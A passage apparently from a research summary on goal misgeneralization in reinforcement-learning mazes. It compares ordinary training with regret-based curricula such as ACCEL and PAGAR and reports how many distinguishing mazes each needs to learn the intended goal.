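| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish |
| Keys and chests | Open chests with keys | Collect keys |

Ordinary training needed about 10% of the mazes to be distinguishing in the first and third environments, and about 1% in the second. The regret-based methods stored mazes where the agent's estimated regret was high and trained on them more often. With the cheese in the corner, all of these methods succeeded when 1% of the mazes were distinguishing. The most advanced one, ACCEL, also edited the stored mazes. When it was given the best possible return in each maze, it was robust at every non-zero share of distinguishing mazes tested, down to 0.001%.

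Without that knowledge, ACCEL estimated the best return from the agent's highest score so far in the maze. With keys and chests, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training because high scores were hard to reach by chance in the distinguishing mazes, which made the regret estimates unreliable. PAGAR has a similar weakness when its antagonist can't find a good policy for the current reward.

If the training distribution contained no distinguishing mazes, ACCEL could succeed only if its edits could create some. The designer's reward must also be correct in these rare mazes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that real rewards may be wrong in these cases, and suggest that future methods treat the true goal as uncertain there.
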